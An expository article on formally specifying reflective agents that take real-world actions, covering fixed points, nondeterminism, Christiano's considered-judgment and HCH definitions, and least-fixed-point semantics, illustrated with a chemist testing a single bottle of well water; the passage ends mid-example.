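# Formal specification of self-reflective agents that take real-world actions

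## The problem of defining a process that acts on the world

A formal specification of a self-reflective agent states precisely which answers or actions count as correct for a process that can consult, predict or revise its own reasoning. The subject draws on computability theory, decision theory and the semantics of programming languages, which is the mathematical study of what programs mean. Some of the interest comes from people who want a machine to do the right thing but have no complete list of right things to give it. They define the right answer indirectly, as whatever a process of reflection would produce.

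A reflective process is fairly simple to define if it only thinks. Defining it gets harder once it may run experiments, build tools or call on itself for help. The process then changes the world it is answering questions about, and the definition may no longer determine a single result.

### Specifications, and why anyone would base one on reflection

A specification describes which behaviours or outputs count as correct, whether or not anyone can compute them. An implementation is a thing that is supposed to behave that way. For a phone app that blocks call centres, the specification might require a blacklist of numbers, an update every few days and a check on each incoming call; the implementation is the code. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, following Raymond Turner, distinguishes a specification from a mere model by what engineers change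 when the description and the system disagree. They correct a model to match the system, but they repair the system to match a specification, because the specification has "correctness jurisdiction over an artefact", in Turner's phrase. He concedes that this is an idealisation. People do rewrite specifications, for instance when one misstates what the client wanted.

A specification can also allow more than one correct output. *Nondeterminism and Guarded Commands* (Apt and Olderog, 2023) discusses a task set by Edsger Dijkstra: given a function f on the numbers 0 to n−1, find a number k such that f(k) ≥ f(i) for every i. If f takes the values 3, 7 and 7 at 0, 1 and 2, then k = 1 and k = 2 are both correct. Usually this does not matter, because someone who wants a maximum point has no reason to prefer one over another. But a specification that is meant to define *the right answer* to a question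 has not yet done so if it allows two incompatible answers.

John Rawls's method for ethics, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, is the philosophical model for defining right answers through reflection. A person begins with considered judgments, which are those she makes while reasonably well informed, calm and without a personal stake. She compares them with general principles and revises whichever side seems weaker until the two agree. In the demanding version, she considers every principle to which her judgments might plausibly conform and all the relevant arguments. Rawls doubted that anyone could get that far, but that is no objection to using the end state as a specification.

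Reflection is attractive as a standard because first answers are affected by haste and mood, and hard questions have no answer key to check them against. Beth Barnes, speaking on the podcast AXRP (2021), described one model of a good answer as what a human would say after more thought and with more resources. But someone can have the ability, opportunity and desire to judge well and still end up confidently and badly wrong. If the outcome of reflection is itself the standard, there is no independent basis for calling that outcome a mistake. Defenders of the method reply that tests of justification should themselves come out of reflection, and that fixing them in advance begs the question. That reply is fair up to a point, but it relies heavily on the process being well defined.

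In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun complain that accounts of reflective equilibrium have been vague, and they build a formal model from an agent's commitments and a theory that tries to systematise them. Paul Christiano's "considered judgment" extends this aim of precision to questions of any kind. A person answers each question with access to their own considered answers to all the others, and may also run experiments.

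### One bottle, two questions

An experiment can use up something that the next experiment needs, whereas thinking about one moral case uses up nothing that the next case needs. Suppose a chemist has a single bottle of water from a well that has since been sealed. She can test the water for lead or for bacteria, but either test uses the whole bottle. She is asked whether the water contains lead and whether it contains harmful bacteria. She answers each question by running the test if there is water left, and otherwise writes "cannot tell". The water contains lead and no bacteria, and both tests are accurate.

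The result of the definition "the answer she would give" depends on how one reads it. In the *one shared world* reading, all calls to the chemist happen in the same laboratory, so in each call she finds what earlier calls left behind. In the *separate copies* reading, every call starts from the same state of the world and doesn't affect any other call.

| Reading | Lead? | Bacteria? | The bottle afterwards |
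|---|---|---|---|
| One shared world, lead question first | yes | cannot tell | empty after the lead test |
| One shared world, bacteria question first | cannot tell | no | empty after the bacteria test |
| Separate copies | yes | no | empty in both copies, after a different test in each |

Separate copies give the most informative pair of answers, and both are true, but a chemist with one bottle could not have obtained both in any single world. This does little harm here, because each test measures something that was already true before she opened the bottle, and such results can be combined safely. Other answers cannot. If she wrote "the bottle went to the lead laboratory" in one copy and "the bottle went to the bacteria laboratory" in the other, each sentence would be true where she wrote it, but the two would not both be true in any copy. Anyone who acts on answers from separate copies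 therefore has to know which of them concern things that the calls don't change.

### Three kinds of mathematical object

Much of the trouble comes from using one kind of object where the situation calls for another. The simplest is a function from questions to answers,

f : Q → A,

where Q is the set of questions and A the set of answers. It has no place for a bottle. The same question always gets the same answer, whatever anybody asked before.

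A map that includes the state of the world has the form

g : Q × S → A × S,

where S is the set of possible world states. It takes a question and a state, and returns an answer and a new state. For the chemist, g(lead, full) = (yes, empty) and g(lead, empty) = (cannot tell, empty). To ask two questions in one shared world, feed the state that comes out of the first call into the second. The upper rows of the table follow from doing this in the two possible orders.

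The plain function can be recovered from g by fixing a starting state s and defining f(q) as the answer part of g(q, s), discarding the new state. With s = full, this gives the separate-copies row. The discarded state is what made the order matter. Moggi (1988), in *Computational lambda-calculus and monads*, argued more generally that treating programs as functions from values to values "wipes out completely" such behaviour as side effects, the changes that a program makes to its surroundings. He instead treats a program with side effects as something that takes a store (the contents of memory) and returns a value together with the modified store, which is the same form as g. This also gives two different ways to pair two computations, depending on which runs first.

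A *policy* maps each *history*, the record of past actions and observations, to the next action or to probabilities over actions. For example, the chemist's policy returns "write: cannot tell" after the history "question about lead arrived; ran the lead test; result positive; question about bacteria arrived". Unlike g, a policy does not include a world. If the water had been clean, the same policy would have led to a different history and different answers, so a policy determines what happens only in combination with an environment.

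The best-known specification written in these terms is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) presents AIXI as choosing each action based on all earlier actions, observations and rewards. AIXI weighs every computable environment that fits this history and takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is uncomputable, but it still defines which actions count as correct.

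AIXI is also assumed to be outside its environment. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains this assumption by distinguishing policy from action. AIXI's actions can adapt to what it perceives, but nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. Demski and Garrabrant compare such an agent to someone playing a video game, who affects the game only through the controller and sees it only on the screen. An agent that is part of its world can affect it and be affected by it in other ways. For example, the chemist's notebook, which holds her history, lies on the same bench as the bottle. A spill can change the record, and enough solvent in the air can change how she reads it.

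Separate copies restore some of this outside position. In the comments on abramdemski and Garrabrant (2018), *Decision Theory*, Scott Garrabrant considered an agent that learns by trying things out. Because it cannot reset, it will eventually try something irreversible, such as shutting itself off. It could instead simulate worlds in which its random choices went the other way and learn from those. Garrabrant noted that this requires assuming the environment does not also learn from the other worlds. If it did, the copies would no longer be separate, because the environment could punish the agent in one world for what the agent did in another.

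### Oracles and fixed points

In computability theory, an *oracle* is a black box that immediately answers any question of some fixed kind. A person with no method for recognising primes can still find the first prime above 90 by using an oracle that answers whether a number is prime. She asks about 91, 92 and so on, and stops at 97.

An oracle's definition becomes circular when the oracle predicts the answers of the person consulting it, because her answers depend on its replies, which are supposed to be her answers. The standard tool for handling such circularity is the *fixed point*, an input that a map returns unchanged. For example, the map "halve the number and add 3" has the fixed point 6, since 6/2 + 3 = 6. For reflection, the input is an entire table of answers, and the output is the table someone produces by reconsidering every question with the input table at hand. A fixed point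 is a table that remains the same after this reconsideration.

Halving has exactly one fixed point among the ordinary numbers, but squaring has two, 0 and 1, and adding 1 has none.

### Unsettled is not the same as random

*Nondeterminism* means that a specification allows several results without giving their probabilities, unlike *randomness*, where it gives them. John McCarthy's operator amb(1, 2), one of the early examples that Apt and Olderog collect, yields 1 or 2. The definition sets no frequency for either result, so a machine that returned 1 on all of a thousand runs would satisfy it. Alan Turing had already described machines that stop at certain points until an outside operator makes an arbitrary choice, and he also gave no probabilities for the operator's choices.

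*A new rule for almost-certain termination of probabilistic- and demonic programs* (2016) distinguishes nondeterminism from randomness. A nondeterministic program maps a starting state to a set of states, a random program maps it to a probability distribution over states, and a program with both features maps it to a set of distributions.

*A Demonic Outcome Logic for Randomized Nondeterminism* (Zilberstein, Kozen and colleagues, 2024) uses a guessing game to show how randomness and nondeterminism interact. A program flips a fair coin, and an adversary picks heads or tails by any method, including flipping a biased coin. If the adversary has to pick before the flip, its pick matches the coin with probability exactly 1/2. If it picks afterwards, the probability of a match can be anything from 0 to 1.

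Suppose the laboratory has not specified which question comes first, and consider the claim that the question about lead will get a test result. Computer scientists call a choice *demonic* when a claim must hold for every possible outcome of the choice. By that standard the claim is false, because the question about bacteria might arrive first. If the choice is *angelic*, one favourable outcome is enough, so the claim is true. If the laboratory tosses a fair coin to decide the order, the claim holds with probability 1/2. The demonic and angelic standards reflect different assumptions about who controls the choice. As *A Decision Procedure for Probabilistic Kleene Algebra with Angelic Nondeterminism* (2025) explains, the demonic view typically assigns it to an outside scheduler that can interleave events arbitrarily, whereas the angelic view leaves it to the programmer.

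### Five ways for the answer to stay open

A definition of the form "whatever the process would produce" can fall short of one result for at least five reasons.

1. **The world's responses.** The chemist's procedure is the same for clean and contaminated water, so the procedure alone does not determine what she will write.
2. **The order and timing of calls.** In one shared world, whichever question arrives first gets the bottle.
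3. **Several fixed points.** If two chemists each ask an oracle whether the other will use the bottle, and each uses it only if the reply is no, then either of them may end up with it, and both outcomes bear the oracle out.
4. **Randomness needed for any fixed point to exist.** A chemist who asks an oracle for her own coming answer, yes or no, and then gives the opposite can follow the same odds as the oracle only if both are random, with yes and no equally likely.
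5. **An unstated starting situation.** "The answer she would give" means one thing if she starts with a full bottle and another if a colleague emptied it yesterday.

These problems need different repairs. A fuller description of the well and the laboratory settles what the tests will find and whether there is any water to test. We can fix the order of calls by convention, or use separate copies and accept answers from different worlds. The contrary chemist must be allowed to answer at random. For the two polite chemists, both outcomes agree with every fact about the water, so someone has to add a *selection rule*, which picks one result where the specification allows several.

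## Considered judgment: every question answered from the same starting point

Before January 2016, Paul Christiano wrote a definition of considered judgment that puts each question to a separate copy of the same person and lets the copies consult one another. On 29 January 2016 he published a simpler version called HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", which he later reposted as *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018). He wrote that he had already talked about many variants of the idea.

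Christiano wanted a way to tell a machine what to do. If J is a function that returns the right answer to any question, a machine can compute J("What should the machine do?") and do that. He would accept very good answers, since a very good machine could help design a better one. It is hard to define what makes an answer right.

### From J to R[J]

Difficult questions depend on other questions. The length of a flight depends on the weather, congestion at the destination and the crew, whose competence depends on each member. Anyone estimating the flight's length would like to have the right answers to these other questions first, and Christiano's definition supplies them.

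He represents each question and answer as a file of at most a gigabyte on one particular computer. A person reads the question file Q and has a few days to write an answer file. She can reason, write programs, talk to a friend or run an experiment. Her computer also contains a black box J, which takes any question file and immediately returns an answer file.

Her final answer, R[Q, J], depends on the question Q and on what J returns. R[J] is the function that assigns R[Q, J] to every question Q, so R turns one complete table of answers into another. For example, if J₀ returns a blank file for every question, R[J₀] contains the answers she would reach in a few days on her own. R[R[J₀]] contains the answers she would reach with R[J₀] as her black box, when she could submit a hundred side questions and immediately get back a few days' work on each.

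Christiano calls R[J] an improved version of J. The person answering can call J as often as she likes, so in some sense her answers should be at least as good as J's. But this depends on how she uses J. If she believes every reply, she will do worse when J's table is full of false answers than when it is blank.

J reflects her considered judgment if

J = R[J].

When this holds, the reply she gets to any side question is exactly what she would have written after spending a few days on that question with the same J. J is then a fixed point of R, a state Christiano calls reflective equilibrium, using Rawls's term.

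### The same days for every question

What the person writes also depends on how she slept, what is in her laboratory and who picks up the phone. Christiano holds all of this fixed by stipulating, in a parenthesis, that the same days begin again for every question and every J, with only the question and the black box changed. He gives the length as two days there and as a few days in most of his text.

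J is a function because every question is answered from the same starting point. In the notation used for the chemist and her bottle, R[Q, J] is the answer part of g(Q, s), where s is the state of the world on the first morning and g describes what happens when she has access to J.

The black box makes separate copies more useful. Suppose the chemist receives the question about lead, with her bottle full. She runs the lead test and asks J whether the water contains harmful bacteria. J returns "no", because in the call for that question the bottle was also full and she used it for the bacteria test. She now has both results, although she owned only one bottle. She could also have kept the bottle sealed and asked J to run each test and report the result. By the same method, an engineer with a single prototype car could learn how it crumples at every speed from 10 to 100 km/h and still have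 the car.

Each call returns only the answer file. If she builds a better detector during a call, the detector disappears with the rest of those days, but she can return its blueprint, its calibration values and the program that runs it. A caller can use the program immediately, but she has to build the detector again from the blueprint, in her own few days and with the parts in her own laboratory.

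Physical work therefore can't accumulate across calls the way intellectual work can. Christiano shows how to spread a long computation over many calls. The person answering a question advances the computation C by one step, to C′, writes the contents of its memory into a new question, and asks J for the result of C′. This works for any computation whose memory fits in a file. A half-grown bacterial culture can't be stored in a file, so if the culture needs five days to grow and a call lasts two, no number of calls will produce it.

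Repeating the same days also gives the chemist a limited kind of foresight. On the first morning she can ask J whether it will rain on the second evening. The copy who receives that question waits until then, looks out of the window and writes down what she sees, and J returns the answer to the chemist at once. She can learn in advance about any event during those days that her actions don't affect. If her actions do affect an event, J's answer describes only what happened to a copy who was working on a different question. For example, a friend who helped that copy at noon may be less helpful to the chemist if she annoyed him at eleven.

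Christiano's wording doesn't specify whether "the same environment" means only the same starting state, or also that chance events such as radioactive decays turn out the same way each time. If chance events repeat, J can give her the lottery numbers that will come up that weekend; otherwise it can give her only one sample of how the draw might go. Both readings give a usable definition, but they give different answers, so a full specification would have to choose one.

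### Facts that nobody has yet

J will not be right about everything. If the person is asked exactly how much Mars weighs, her answer can only be as good as her information and a few days of measurement allow. Calling J doesn't help much, since all the copies have the same instruments. Christiano also treats sufficiently complex computations as empirical facts, presumably meaning those too large to pass along from file to file.

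He doubts this is a drawback. Suppose a machine consults J about what to do, and the best action depends on the exact weight of Mars. The answer may be to do an experiment, which is the right answer under any definition of considered judgment. Even if the definition gave the person the results of all possible experiments, the machine wouldn't have those results, so it would still have to do the experiment before it could act on them. Once some evidence is in, considered judgment can make extremely efficient use of it.

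This is convincing for Mars, which nobody can weigh more exactly in a weekend, but less so for the bottle. If a machine asks what to do about the well, the chemist can run a test during her call instead of recommending one. She finds lead and answers "install a filter", which is the right answer under the definition even though nobody in the machine's world has opened the bottle. "Do an experiment" is the right answer only when the experiment is too long or too large for a call.

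The machine then needs a way to get that answer. Christiano points out that anyone who can compute J can compute R[Q, J] by giving him a few days with the question. This can be done repeatedly for questions he can settle by thinking, but only once for the lead question, because running the real test uses up the water in the bottle. His proposal for building J replaces most of these sessions with predictions of what he would have said, but a predictor with no information about the water cannot supply the test result either.

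Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* surveys ways to build large answers out of many short pieces of human work, and describes what changes when the helpers share one real world. Looking something up on Wikipedia is still harmless if the page changes slowly compared with the work. But every message in a conversation with a user changes the situation, so helpers with direct access to the user would interfere with each other.

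Ought suggests two remedies. The first is to control access to the outside resource with a token that nobody can copy. A helper who passes the token on loses access, and sending a message to the resource uses up the token and returns a new one with the reply. A token for the chemist's bottle would work the same way, except that the test would return no new token. The second remedy keeps the helpers from interacting with the world directly. The whole tree of helpers works out a single action, someone carries it out, and the tree starts again with the new observation added to the record. The bottle of water would then yield only one test result.

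### Why at least one J exists

We have not yet shown that any J satisfies J = R[J]. If J can give only definite answers, there may be no such J, as with the contrary chemist, who gives the opposite of whatever J predicts for her. Christiano says in one line that at least one *randomised* function always satisfies the equation, by Brouwer's fixed point theorem. The argument can be filled in as follows.

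1. There are finitely many questions and answers. A gigabyte is eight billion bits, so there are fewer than 2^8,000,000,001 possible files.
2. A randomised J gives each question q a probability J(a | q) for every possible answer a, and these probabilities add up to 1. We can write the whole of J as a finite, if absurdly long, list of numbers, which makes it a point in a space with finitely many dimensions. Let K be the set of all such points. K is *convex*, because mixing two tables of probabilities in any proportion gives another such table. It is also *compact*, which here means that it is bounded and contains its own edges.
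3. R is *continuous*: a small enough change in J makes only a small change in R[J]. To see why, note that each call takes the computer some time, so within a few days the person can make at most some fixed number T of calls. Take one possible record of her session, in which she asks q₁, …, qₖ, gets the replies a₁, …, aₖ, with k no larger than T, and ends by writing a. The probability of this record is

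   c · J(a₁ | q₁) · … · J(aₖ | qₖ),

   where c collects the chances on her side and does not depend on J. Adding up all the records that end in a gives the probability that she answers a. The result is a polynomial in the entries of J, and polynomials are continuous.
4. Brouwer's theorem says that a continuous map from a non-empty compact convex set of this kind into itself leaves at least one point where it is. So K contains a J with J = R[J].

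For the contrary chemist, the only fixed point is p = 1/2, where p is J's probability of saying "yes".

Step 3 requires J to be a black box. If she could open it and read J's probability p of saying yes, she could adopt the rule "say yes if p is at most 1/2, and otherwise say no". Her own probability of saying yes would then be 1 when p is at most 1/2 and 0 when p is larger, so it could never equal p. From outside the box, she can only estimate p by calling J many times. With finitely many calls, her estimate sometimes falls on the wrong side of 1/2 when p is close to it. Her probability of saying yes therefore changes continuously with p instead of jumping, and a fixed point exists again.

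The theorem does not show how to find J, how many such functions exist, or whether they are any good, and some may be harmful.

### Must two identical calls agree?

If J is deterministic, it always gives the same answer to the same question. If J is random, Christiano's definition doesn't specify whether a repeated question can get a different answer. The simplest assumption is that every call is a new draw. *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* models a related self-referential device, an oracle, as a black box that gives one of two answers to each query, with a set probability. Alternatively, J could store its first reply to a question and repeat it for the rest of the session. Ought lists this kind of storage, called caching, as a way to save work.

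Whether J caches its replies or draws new ones can change the same person's considered judgment. Suppose she handles some yes-or-no question by asking J the question twice. If the two replies agree, she gives the opposite answer, and if they differ, she says yes. Let p be the probability that J says yes. With new draws, she says no only when both replies are yes, which has probability p². A fixed point therefore needs p = 1 − p², so p is about 0.618. With caching, the two replies always agree, so she always gives the opposite answer. A fixed point then needs p = 1 − p, so p is 1/2.

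The existence proof holds in both cases, because caching only removes repeated factors from the products in step 3. It would fail if identical calls had to agree everywhere. The contrary chemist reads an answer to her question and then writes an answer to the same question, so no J could satisfy her if the two had to match. The random solution works because the two answers can be different draws from the same distribution.

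New draws can also produce inconsistent answers to related questions. Suppose two routes up a mountain are equally good, and J picks between them at random. She asks for the best route, and J returns the north route. She then asks what equipment the best route requires, and gets a list for the south route. To avoid this, she can ask for the whole plan in one file or copy the first answer into the second question. Caching alone would not help, because the two questions are different files and J would draw separately for each.

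Caching a fixed person's replies is safe only because every call starts from the same morning. If the calls shared one world, a cached reply that there is enough water for a test would become false as soon as somebody ran a test.

### HCH and the chess recursion

HCH has no files or days, but it keeps the self-reference. A man named Hugh has a machine that answers each question by perfectly imitating how Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano called this the best way he knew to precisely specify "a human's enlightened judgment", but added that it had plenty of problems. Rafael Harth observed in the comments on *Humans Consulting HCH* that HCH is a family of definitions, one for each choice of human and of how long each copy gets to think.

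In another comment there, Richard_Kennaway asked how the process ever ends. If the real Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, so does the perfect copy, and so does the copy's copy. Vaniver replied that this is a problem only for some ways of using the machine. If Hugh passes the question on unchanged, he gets an infinite chain of copies in which nobody does any work. If he answers the questions he can manage and splits the others into smaller ones, the answers get back to him. He can also attach a note saying how far the question has already been divided, or report that he made no progress.

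Christiano uses chess as an example of a method that works. Suppose the question is whether white can force a win from a given position. If the position is checkmate, the person reads off the result. If it is white's turn, she asks J about the position after each legal move and answers "yes" if at least one of them is a win for white. If it is black's turn, she answers "yes" only if all of them are.

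Assume that J = R[J]. Her answers are right for positions where the game is already over, because she doesn't use J for those. Now suppose they are right whenever at most n moves remain. If at most n + 1 moves remain, every position she asks J about has at most n moves left, so J's replies are right and so is her answer. By induction, she is right about every position, including the opening one. She asks only a few dozen questions in any one call and doesn't need to be especially good at chess.

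The induction requires the number of remaining moves to decrease with each question. Chess positions can repeat, so she may otherwise ask about position X while answering a question about Y, and about Y while answering the question about X. Christiano warns that such a loop could get any value, even though the correct verdict is a draw. She can prevent it by including a move limit in each question and lowering it by one each time. The queries are then well-founded, meaning that every chain of questions ends in one she answers without J, and only one set of answers to them satisfies J = R[J].

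The same trick works for many searches. To find the best design that fits in a file, she can split the candidates into those whose next bit is 0 and those whose next bit is 1, ask J for the best of each group and compare the two winners. After at most about eight billion rounds of splitting, each group contains a single design. She can therefore find the best design if she can reliably tell which of two designs is better. Christiano also wants her to ask J which lines of reasoning to pursue and what she may have overlooked. He thinks that with all this help, her account of physics could be as good as the current one.

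All of this assumes that J replies at once. Ought calls this the cleanest assumption for the abstract problem, because if the helpers' time counted, the top person's time would limit the entire tree. Harth describes HCH as freezing time for whoever is waiting. For a chemist, time would also have to stop at the bench, or her sample would age while she waited.

### Strong HCH: copies one can talk to again

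In the original version, now often called weak HCH, a call consists of one question and one answer. Any follow-up question goes to a new copy, who knows nothing of the first exchange unless the caller includes it. Christiano later proposed a stronger version that allows conversations. In Ought's description, a person who sends a message to the agent labelled @1 receives a reply and a new label, @2, for that agent as it is after the exchange. A follow-up to @2 produces @3. The earlier labels still work, so she can go back to @1 and ask something else, and that agent will have no memory of the earlier conversation.

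Messages can also contain pointers, which are labels for data that the recipient may open or pass on unread. In Ought's example, a helper with 15 minutes could not sort a list of a million items if she had to read the whole list first. With pointers, she can handle it a little at a time.

What a label stands for matters a lot for experiments. If it stands for a copy together with her laboratory, then a detector that the copy built while answering the first message is still on her bench when the second arrives. The caller still receives only text, but the caller can now send instructions to someone who has the detector. If each message also brings a new two-day allowance, the culture that needed five days can finish growing during the third exchange. Both results depend on a generous reading of what a label covers. Ought's labels cover agents, and it warns that an outside user or computer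 can't be treated in the same way.

Real people can't go back to an earlier state of mind either. Ought instead keeps a written workspace for each label and lets different workers continue from it. This loses whatever the first worker knew but did not write down. Ought insists that old versions stay unchanged because it wants every helper to have a simple job, which is to return what is most helpful to whoever called her. If a helper could change things that affected distant parts of the tree, it would be much less clear what doing her job well meant.

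### Is the person capable enough?

Christiano says that a four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than her first reaction. The same would hold for an adult with a few seconds per question. This is a serious objection to calling the result "the right answer", because a wiser person might likewise think that the procedure was fine but the rest of us were not smart enough to carry it out.

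He replies that there may be a threshold, which he calls universality, and that adults with a few days may be above it. An adult knows to ask J "How should I approach this question?" and has time to use the reply. The threshold is easy to see in chess, where the child would play terribly even with access to her own considered judgment, while an adult who follows the recursion would probably play perfectly. *Paul’s research agenda FAQ*, a summary of Christiano's views that he broadly endorsed, contains a similar conjecture that some people may have passed a "rationality threshold", so that long thinking without adversarial pressure leads them only to correct conclusions. It also includes the caveat that a process might lead a person to accept almost anything, even if she approves of every step.

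Chess is a favourable case, though, because the rules specify exactly how to divide the problem and what counts as winning. Ought notes that a mechanism with recursion and pointers can carry out any computation, since each helper can perform one step of a simple universal machine. But this doesn't help much with political economy, because the person at the top still has to know which program to run.

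A commenter on *Humans Consulting HCH*, cousin_it, asked about a limited version in which each person has one day and ten questions, in a tree with ten levels of people. That is about 1.1 billion people doing some three million years of work in total. paulfchristiano guessed that such a tree could roughly go from knowing no calculus to general relativity, at least with pointers, but added that this was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it objected that a day is not enough to become fluent even in calculus. They disagree about whether understanding can be passed on through written notes. If some of it comes only with training, people in the tree will repeatedly need that training and have only a day to get it.

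Mistakes also spread through the tree. Christiano compares this to computing with unreliable parts, where an error-correcting step helps only if it removes more errors than it introduces. He expects careful people to meet that condition, and thinks this could be another source of universality. He admits that the more guarded the human is, the less capable the system becomes. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a similar but broader complaint about Christiano's later plan for training AI systems. Each reply he receives settles one difficulty but seems to make others worse, and he sees no single set of design choices that would make the whole scheme work.

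If there is no threshold, the child's failure strongly suggests that adults will get wrong answers too, but Christiano thinks our considered judgment would at least be much wiser than we are. That is a good reason to take advice from J, but a weaker reason to let J define what is right, because a better-equipped person who followed the same procedure might arrive at a different J.

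## Which answer a circular definition picks out

Two different functions can satisfy J = R[J] even when the person, her laboratory and her procedure stay the same. In a comment on paulfchristiano's post about HCH, cousin_it pointed out that the process behind HCH probably has many fixed points, some of them weird. HCH might answer every question with a "universal answer", a text that brainwashes the reader into giving the same text as their own answer. Or it might be irrationally convinced that God exists and that it has a proof it can't communicate. This could happen if each copy trusts the next copy's conviction and no copy ever had the proof.

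paulfchristiano replied that if the queries aren't well-founded, there is "a class of solutions" even after one has specified the human. If one of the solutions is bad, he thought, somebody has to do the work of ruling it out, and he wouldn't count on a method magically finding the right one.

Christiano had raised the same problem when he defined considered judgment. Suppose J answers every question with a virus V, and reading V leads the person to answer her own question with V. Then J = R[J], so V is her considered judgment about everything. He thought such an extreme case was unlikely, because she can answer some questions directly and probably wouldn't answer those with a complicated virus. It is also unclear whether any text could affect a reader this way. But he found unexpected and harmful answers more plausible once she runs brute-force searches or asks questions that depend on each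 other in a circle. A harmful influence could also spread through related questions without copying itself exactly.

He is optimistic mainly because J replies at once, which lets the person check her own reasoning in enormous detail with almost no effort. He expects that enough checking would catch every plausible failure of this kind. But many of these checks are themselves calls to J, so if J returns V for every question, it also returns V when she asks whether it is safe to trust the answer.

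A rough calculation, which is not Christiano's, shows how careful she has to be. Suppose she makes n calls in each session, and each reply is V with probability v, independently of the others. If she sees V at least once, she ends up answering V with probability s, and otherwise she never writes it. A fixed point then needs

v = s(1 − (1 − v)ⁿ).

One solution is v = 0, where V never appears. When v is small, the right-hand side is close to snv, so for n above 1 there is a second solution exactly when sn is greater than 1. If she makes 100 calls (n = 100) and gives in to V in one of every fifty sessions where she sees it (s = 0.02), sn is 2. In the second solution, about 1.6% of all answers are V, and about 80% of sessions contain it. Extra checking makes her less likely to give in but exposes her to more replies, so it helps only if it lowers s by a larger factor than it raises n.

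### Asking only smaller questions

If scrutiny were not enough, Christiano would focus on well-founded queries. In the comments on HCH, Richard_Kennaway suggested one way to get them. Hugh asks the machine only questions that are "smaller" than his own in some well-ordered sense, and does the rest of the work himself.

Charguéraud, in *The Optimal Fixed Point Combinator*, gives a general condition under which this works. Choose an ordering of the questions in which no chain of smaller and smaller questions goes on forever. Suppose that whenever J₁ and J₂ agree on every question smaller than q, the person's answer to q is the same with either of them:

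R[q, J₁] = R[q, J₂].

Then exactly one J satisfies J = R[J], provided at least one answer is possible. To see why there can't be two, suppose J₁ and J₂ are both solutions and agree on every question smaller than q. Then J₁(q) = R[q, J₁] = R[q, J₂] = J₂(q), so they also agree on q. By induction, they agree on every question. The same argument works for randomised answers if "agree" means "give the same probabilities".

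Under this condition, V can't sustain itself circularly. It appears only if somebody writes it without having received it from J. The single solution may still be wrong, because an ordinary mistake at the bottom of a chain can be passed upwards.

The condition also restricts one of the most useful things the person can do, which is to ask J what she should ask next. If she then asks the question J recommends, how does she know it is smaller than her own? Charguéraud discusses a function with the same structure:

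f(x) = 0 if x = 0, and otherwise f(f(x − 1)).

The inner call takes x − 1, which is smaller than x. The outer call takes whatever number the inner call returns, and showing that this number is smaller than x requires already knowing something about f. We can solve this by proving by induction both that f finishes and that it always returns 0. The person could similarly look for a guarantee that J recommends only smaller questions, but it would be easier to discard any recommended question that isn't smaller.

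A counter like the move limit in chess makes any set of queries well-founded, but it becomes part of the question. The answer with 10 rounds left may differ from the answer with 1,000 rounds left, and someone has to choose the starting number. Vaniver suggested that Hugh could instead pass along the whole chain of earlier questions. If a copy needs A to answer B, and somebody higher up needs B to answer A, the copy could then see the loop, but it would still have to decide what to answer.

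Kennaway doubted that Hugh gains much by asking smaller questions. He saw no clear benefit unless the machine simulates Hugh faster than Hugh thinks, and even then Hugh gets only the answer he would have reached unaided. This is arguably good for a definition of the right answer, because it connects J to something a person could work out with enough time. But the equivalence isn't quite true when Hugh can run experiments. With one bottle of well water, Hugh alone can run only one test, but each of his copies also has a bottle, so together they can run more.

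The uniqueness proof also depends on separate copies. In one shared world, the order of the calls can change the answers even if every query is well-founded.

Well-founded queries are sufficient for a single solution, but they aren't necessary. Charguéraud gives three definitions in which f calls itself on the same input forever:

- f(x) = f(x), which every function satisfies;
- f(x) = 1 + f(x), which no function on the natural numbers satisfies;
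- f(x) = f(x) − f(x), which only the constant function 0 satisfies.

The fact that a chain of consultation never ends therefore doesn't tell us how many solutions there are.

### Starting from no answers

Programming languages let people write circular definitions, so computer scientists had to decide which function such a definition stands for. Manna and Vuillemin (1972), in *Fixpoint Approach to the Theory of Computation*, discuss this program on the integers:

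F(x, y) = y + 1 if x = y, and otherwise F(x, F(x − 1, y + 1)).

Each of these three functions satisfies the circular definition. The first always returns x + 1. The second returns x + 1 if x is at least y, and y − 1 otherwise. The third returns x + 1 if x is at least y and x − y is even, and has no value otherwise. For x = 4 and y = 2, all three return 5. For x = 1 and y = 4, the first returns 2, the second returns 3 and the third has no value.

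The third function is the *least fixed point*. Wherever it has a value, every other solution has the same value. Manna and Vuillemin take it as the meaning of the program, following Dana Scott's theory of program semantics. They credit Stephen Kleene with proving that every recursive program has exactly one least fixed point.

We can build the function that a circular definition picks out in stages. For example, the factorial function is defined by f(0) = 1 and f(x) = x · f(x − 1) for larger x. We start with a function f₀ that has no values. Putting f₀ into the right-hand side of the definition gives f₁, which has a value only at 0. Putting in f₁ gives f₂, which has values at 0 and 1, and so on, so every natural number gets its factorial at some stage.

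Tzameret (2000), in *Fixpoints*, gives Kleene's proof that this construction leads to the least fixed point. The map must be *monotonic*, which means that adding information to the input can add to the output but never change or remove what was already there. It must also be *continuous*, which means that applying it to the limit of the stages gives the limit of the results. Let g be any solution. The first stage has no values, so it can't conflict with g. If one stage agrees with g wherever that stage has a value, then by monotonicity so does the next. The limit therefore agrees with g wherever the limit has a value. Since g could be any solution, the limit is the least one.

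Applied to J, this starts with a box that never replies, and the clock stops for anyone who calls it. In the first round, the person answers only the questions she can settle without J. In the second, she also answers questions that need only first-round replies. V never gets started unless she writes it unprompted, and a question she can answer only by asking J that same question never gets an answer.

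Stopping the clock matters because Christiano's person has a few days to answer and would otherwise notice that the box hadn't replied. Suppose the contrary chemist says "yes" if she gets no reply for an hour, and otherwise says the opposite of J's reply. With no reply, she says "yes". If the box then returns "yes", she says "no", and if it next returns "no", she says "yes" again. Extra information has changed her answer, so the map isn't monotonic and the stages never settle.

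Even with a monotonic map, the result of actually running the program depends on the order of the calls. Manna and Vuillemin give the example

F(x, y) = 1 if x = 0, and otherwise F(x − 1, F(x, y)).

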